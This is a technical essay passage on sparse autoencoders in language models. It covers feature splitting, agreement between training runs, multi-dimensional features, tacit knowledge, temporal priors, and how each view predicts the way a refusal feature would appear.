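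Dorrell checked an SAE of this type on GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents active often enough to test, none of the roughly 14 million pairs broke the condition. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in their largest SAE on the Gemini model. However, they looked for correlated activity rather than strict nesting.

Both proofs can be right because they concern different objectives. The SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained limit how many latents can be active but don't penalize the size of their activations. As in the earlier example of absorption, replacing two active latents with one along their sum can lower the total activation from 2 to 1.41. An L1 penalty favors this replacement even when a limit on the number of active latents would allow both.

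The two theories also predict different results as SAEs grow. Dorrell shows that, with an L1 penalty and unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can give every ray of data its own latent. A ray is a set of activations that point the same way from the SAE's bias and differ only in strength. Splitting would then end only when every distinct ray had its own latent. In the theory by Peng and colleagues, additional latents represent rarer atoms, and common atoms do not split. So whether a model has one sparsest description depends partly on whether "sparse" means few active latents or low total activation.

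### When training runs agree

No one has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE against, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines identifiability as agreement between training runs. It counts an SAE as nearly identifiable if two runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and latent values, apart from order and sign. The paper calls this a "bare minimum", since two runs that disagree can't both have found the true features.

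Its theorem gives four conditions for such agreement:

- Both SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error.
- Latents that are active on the same input, or on any two inputs, have decoder vectors that are close to being at right angles.
- No two latents always occur together, and each latent occurs in varied combinations.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough.

The condition on the decoder vectors matters because two SAEs with the same dictionary can still decompose the same activation differently. Suppose the decoder vectors are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.6, 0.8) equals both d₁ + d₃ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. Both decompositions are exact and use two latents. If d₃ belonged to the refusal latent, that latent would be active in an SAE that used the first decomposition and inactive in one that used the second.

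The paper tested several changes intended to meet these conditions. The table shows how far two runs agreed about which latents were active, where 1 means complete agreement:

| Type of SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK, which allows negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping decoder vectors | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a more powerful encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 |

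The artificial data came from a known dictionary of 4,096 directions, and the SAEs had the same number of latents. The most elaborate version was almost perfectly consistent on this data but the least consistent on real activations, even though it reconstructed them most accurately. The paper attributes this to difficulties in optimisation. Another possibility is that activations in Pythia-160M are not sums of a few directions from one dictionary, in which case better training alone would not make the SAEs consistent.

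### Features that always occur together

Both sets of conditions require features to sometimes occur apart. If features a and b are always present with the same strength s, the activation contains s(a + b). Any other pair of vectors with the same sum fits equally well, so no amount of such data can determine a and b separately. Features that rarely occur together are the easiest to recover. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can recover every feature when features are so rare that an input almost never contains two of them, provided that the SAE is wide enough and no two features point in similar directions.

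Harm and refusal features usually occur together, and Zhao and colleagues separated them by studying cases where only one was present. Conversations with a well-behaved chat model contain few such cases, so an SAE trained on them could easily merge harm and refusal into one latent. That latent would be stable across seeds, since the same correlation in the training data would favor merging them in every run. Adding successful jailbreaks and wrongly refused requests to the SAE's training text should help separate them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

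Interventions can sometimes distinguish variables that passive data can't. If an experimenter has a candidate direction for harm alone, adding it to the model's activations shows whether it affects the later layers differently than refusal does. Two variables that look like one in the sparsest description can therefore still be separate in the model's computation.

### Features with no preferred axes

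Another objection is that some features may not have one direction each. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that people often merge under the name "linear representation": that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. The second claim, which Olah considers much more important, allows features with several dimensions.

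Every point on such a feature defines a ray. Moving along a ray changes the feature's intensity, and moving to another ray changes its meaning. Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, but none is privileged, so a list of the "true" one-dimensional features would be either infinite or arbitrarily chosen.

Olah suggests using continuity to tell one multi-dimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues later found a similar pattern for early and late times of day in Mistral 7B.

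The formal definition of reducibility doesn't guarantee preferred axes either. If a two-dimensional feature's values form a round, normally distributed cloud, its two coordinates are independent however the axes are rotated. The feature then counts as reducible to two one-dimensional features, but infinitely many pairs fit equally well.

The uniqueness theorem does not resolve this objection, because its conditions exclude such cases. The three decoder vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° in the earlier example of a circular concept sum to zero, which violates the requirement that directions not cancel out. A pair of opposite directions also violates it, yet Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored features in such pairs.

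Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce curved shapes if their strengths are correlated. They show that small sets of latents can reconstruct the curves for dates and colours. This shows that curves are compatible with atoms, but not that those latents are the right ones, since many sets of latents can span the same space. The evidence would be more convincing if every new training seed produced the same set. Bhalla and colleagues expect the set to vary between seeds, because a curved feature can be divided up in many equally valid ways. They also point out that amplifying a latent that covers only a small part of a curve pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, which may be one reason why steering with single latents is often unreliable.

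### Knowledge without a feature

Smith questions the more basic assumption that everything a model has learned must correspond to a feature. The essay's target is the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a large enough list of understandable features would completely describe a model's computation. If this hypothesis were true, a developer could check a model for safety by going through the list.

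Smith, who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a number. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly without having such a part. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations found better results for it. The chosen move is then stored somewhere, but the reason for choosing it exists only in the search as a whole. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal search like this inside a language model and uses the example only to show that tacit knowledge is possible.

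Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on its use in the network. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" leaves open whether that feature responds only to the alphabet or also to grammar. In experiments on small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one task, but their strongest examples in ordinary text suggested something narrower. Labels based on those examples would have missed what the latents did in that task.

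In the discussion below the essay, Smith notes that the strong hypothesis predicts a set of features on which well-tuned SAEs should converge, and that there was no known evidence of this even in toy models. The persistent latents that Peng and colleagues found are roughly that kind of evidence. They weaken this part of Smith's case but not the argument about tacit knowledge, because a model could have a unique dictionary of features and still compute much of its output in ways that none of them describes. That argument is hard to test, since failing to find a feature may only mean that the SAE was too small. Smith has since written that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

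### Equal reconstructions from different assumptions

Every method of finding features assumes something about what features are like. If different assumptions lead to different units that reconstruct the activations equally well, reconstruction can't show which units are right.

Standard SAEs treat each token separately. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* assumes that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word. It reserves 20% of the latents for meaning and adds a loss term that encourages them to take similar values on adjacent tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs explained 75% of the variance, the same as Matryoshka SAEs and one percentage point less than an ordinary type of SAE. Automatic scores for how well labels fit the latents were also the same.

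The latents were nevertheless quite different. The paper compared preferred and rejected chatbot replies in an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness to find latents whose average values differed between the two. In the temporal SAE, these included "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". In the Matryoshka SAE, they included latents such as "specific bicycle components". The temporal latents were also better for steering, because they produced more coherent text for the same success in adding a concept. They are probably more useful to a safety team, but that doesn't mean they are the variables the model computes with.

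Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the usual SAE loss amounts to assuming that latents at different tokens are independent and that activations need about the same number of latents throughout a text. Neither assumption holds in the models they studied. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations became more complex as a text went on.

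Their alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new, and applies a sparse code only to the new part. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as the best standard SAE. The predictable part grouped the tokens of a story by event, whereas standard latents mostly grouped them by word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the standard latents followed the misleading one.

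Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their own method assumes the new information at each token is independent of what came before. The predictable part isn't a sparse list, so it doesn't provide a rival set of labelled features. Their results better support the claim that standard SAEs leave structure hidden than the claim that any particular replacement is correct.

### What each view predicts for refusal

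The theory of atoms doesn't specify which human concepts are atoms. Refusal could be a single atom or a combination of several, such as recognising harm and deciding to decline. If it is instead a multi-dimensional feature, the latents that represent it are partly arbitrary. These possibilities lead to different predictions for SAEs trained on a chat model with suitable data and enough active latents:

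| Refusal is | As the SAE grows | With a new seed | Effect of removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One atom | One latent appears and stays | The same latent returns | Removing its direction stops every kind of refusal |
| Several atoms | A small set appears and stays | The same set returns | Each member's removal has its own effect |
| A subspace with no preferred axes | The latents keep changing | Different latents span the same subspace | Only removing the whole subspace has the same effect every time |

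Existing results fit the theory of atoms in one respect. Kissane and colleagues found a good refusal latent in an SAE trained on chat data but not in one trained on web text, where refusals are rare. If refusal is an atom, a much larger SAE trained on the same web text should have a latent for it. If no such SAE does, however large, refusal may be a mixture that only looks like a single feature in chat data.

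The evidence that harm and refusal can occur separately favours several atoms over one. It doesn't rule out a subspace, and the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found don't settle whether there is a subspace or several atoms. To apply Olah's continuity test, an experimenter could steer a model halfway between the directions for harmful and unclear requests. If the model gave a coherent intermediate reason for refusing, such as that the request is too vague to rule out misuse, that would favour a continuous feature. If it gave one reason or the other, or listed both, separate atoms would be more likely.

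On Smith's view, a refusal latent could be real and unique and still reveal little about why the model refuses. Smith mentions the refusal direction as an example of a model storing a decision explicitly, but this does not imply that the model also stores its reasons. A monitor could then detect that the model is about to refuse even if no latent represents the computation that led to the refusal.
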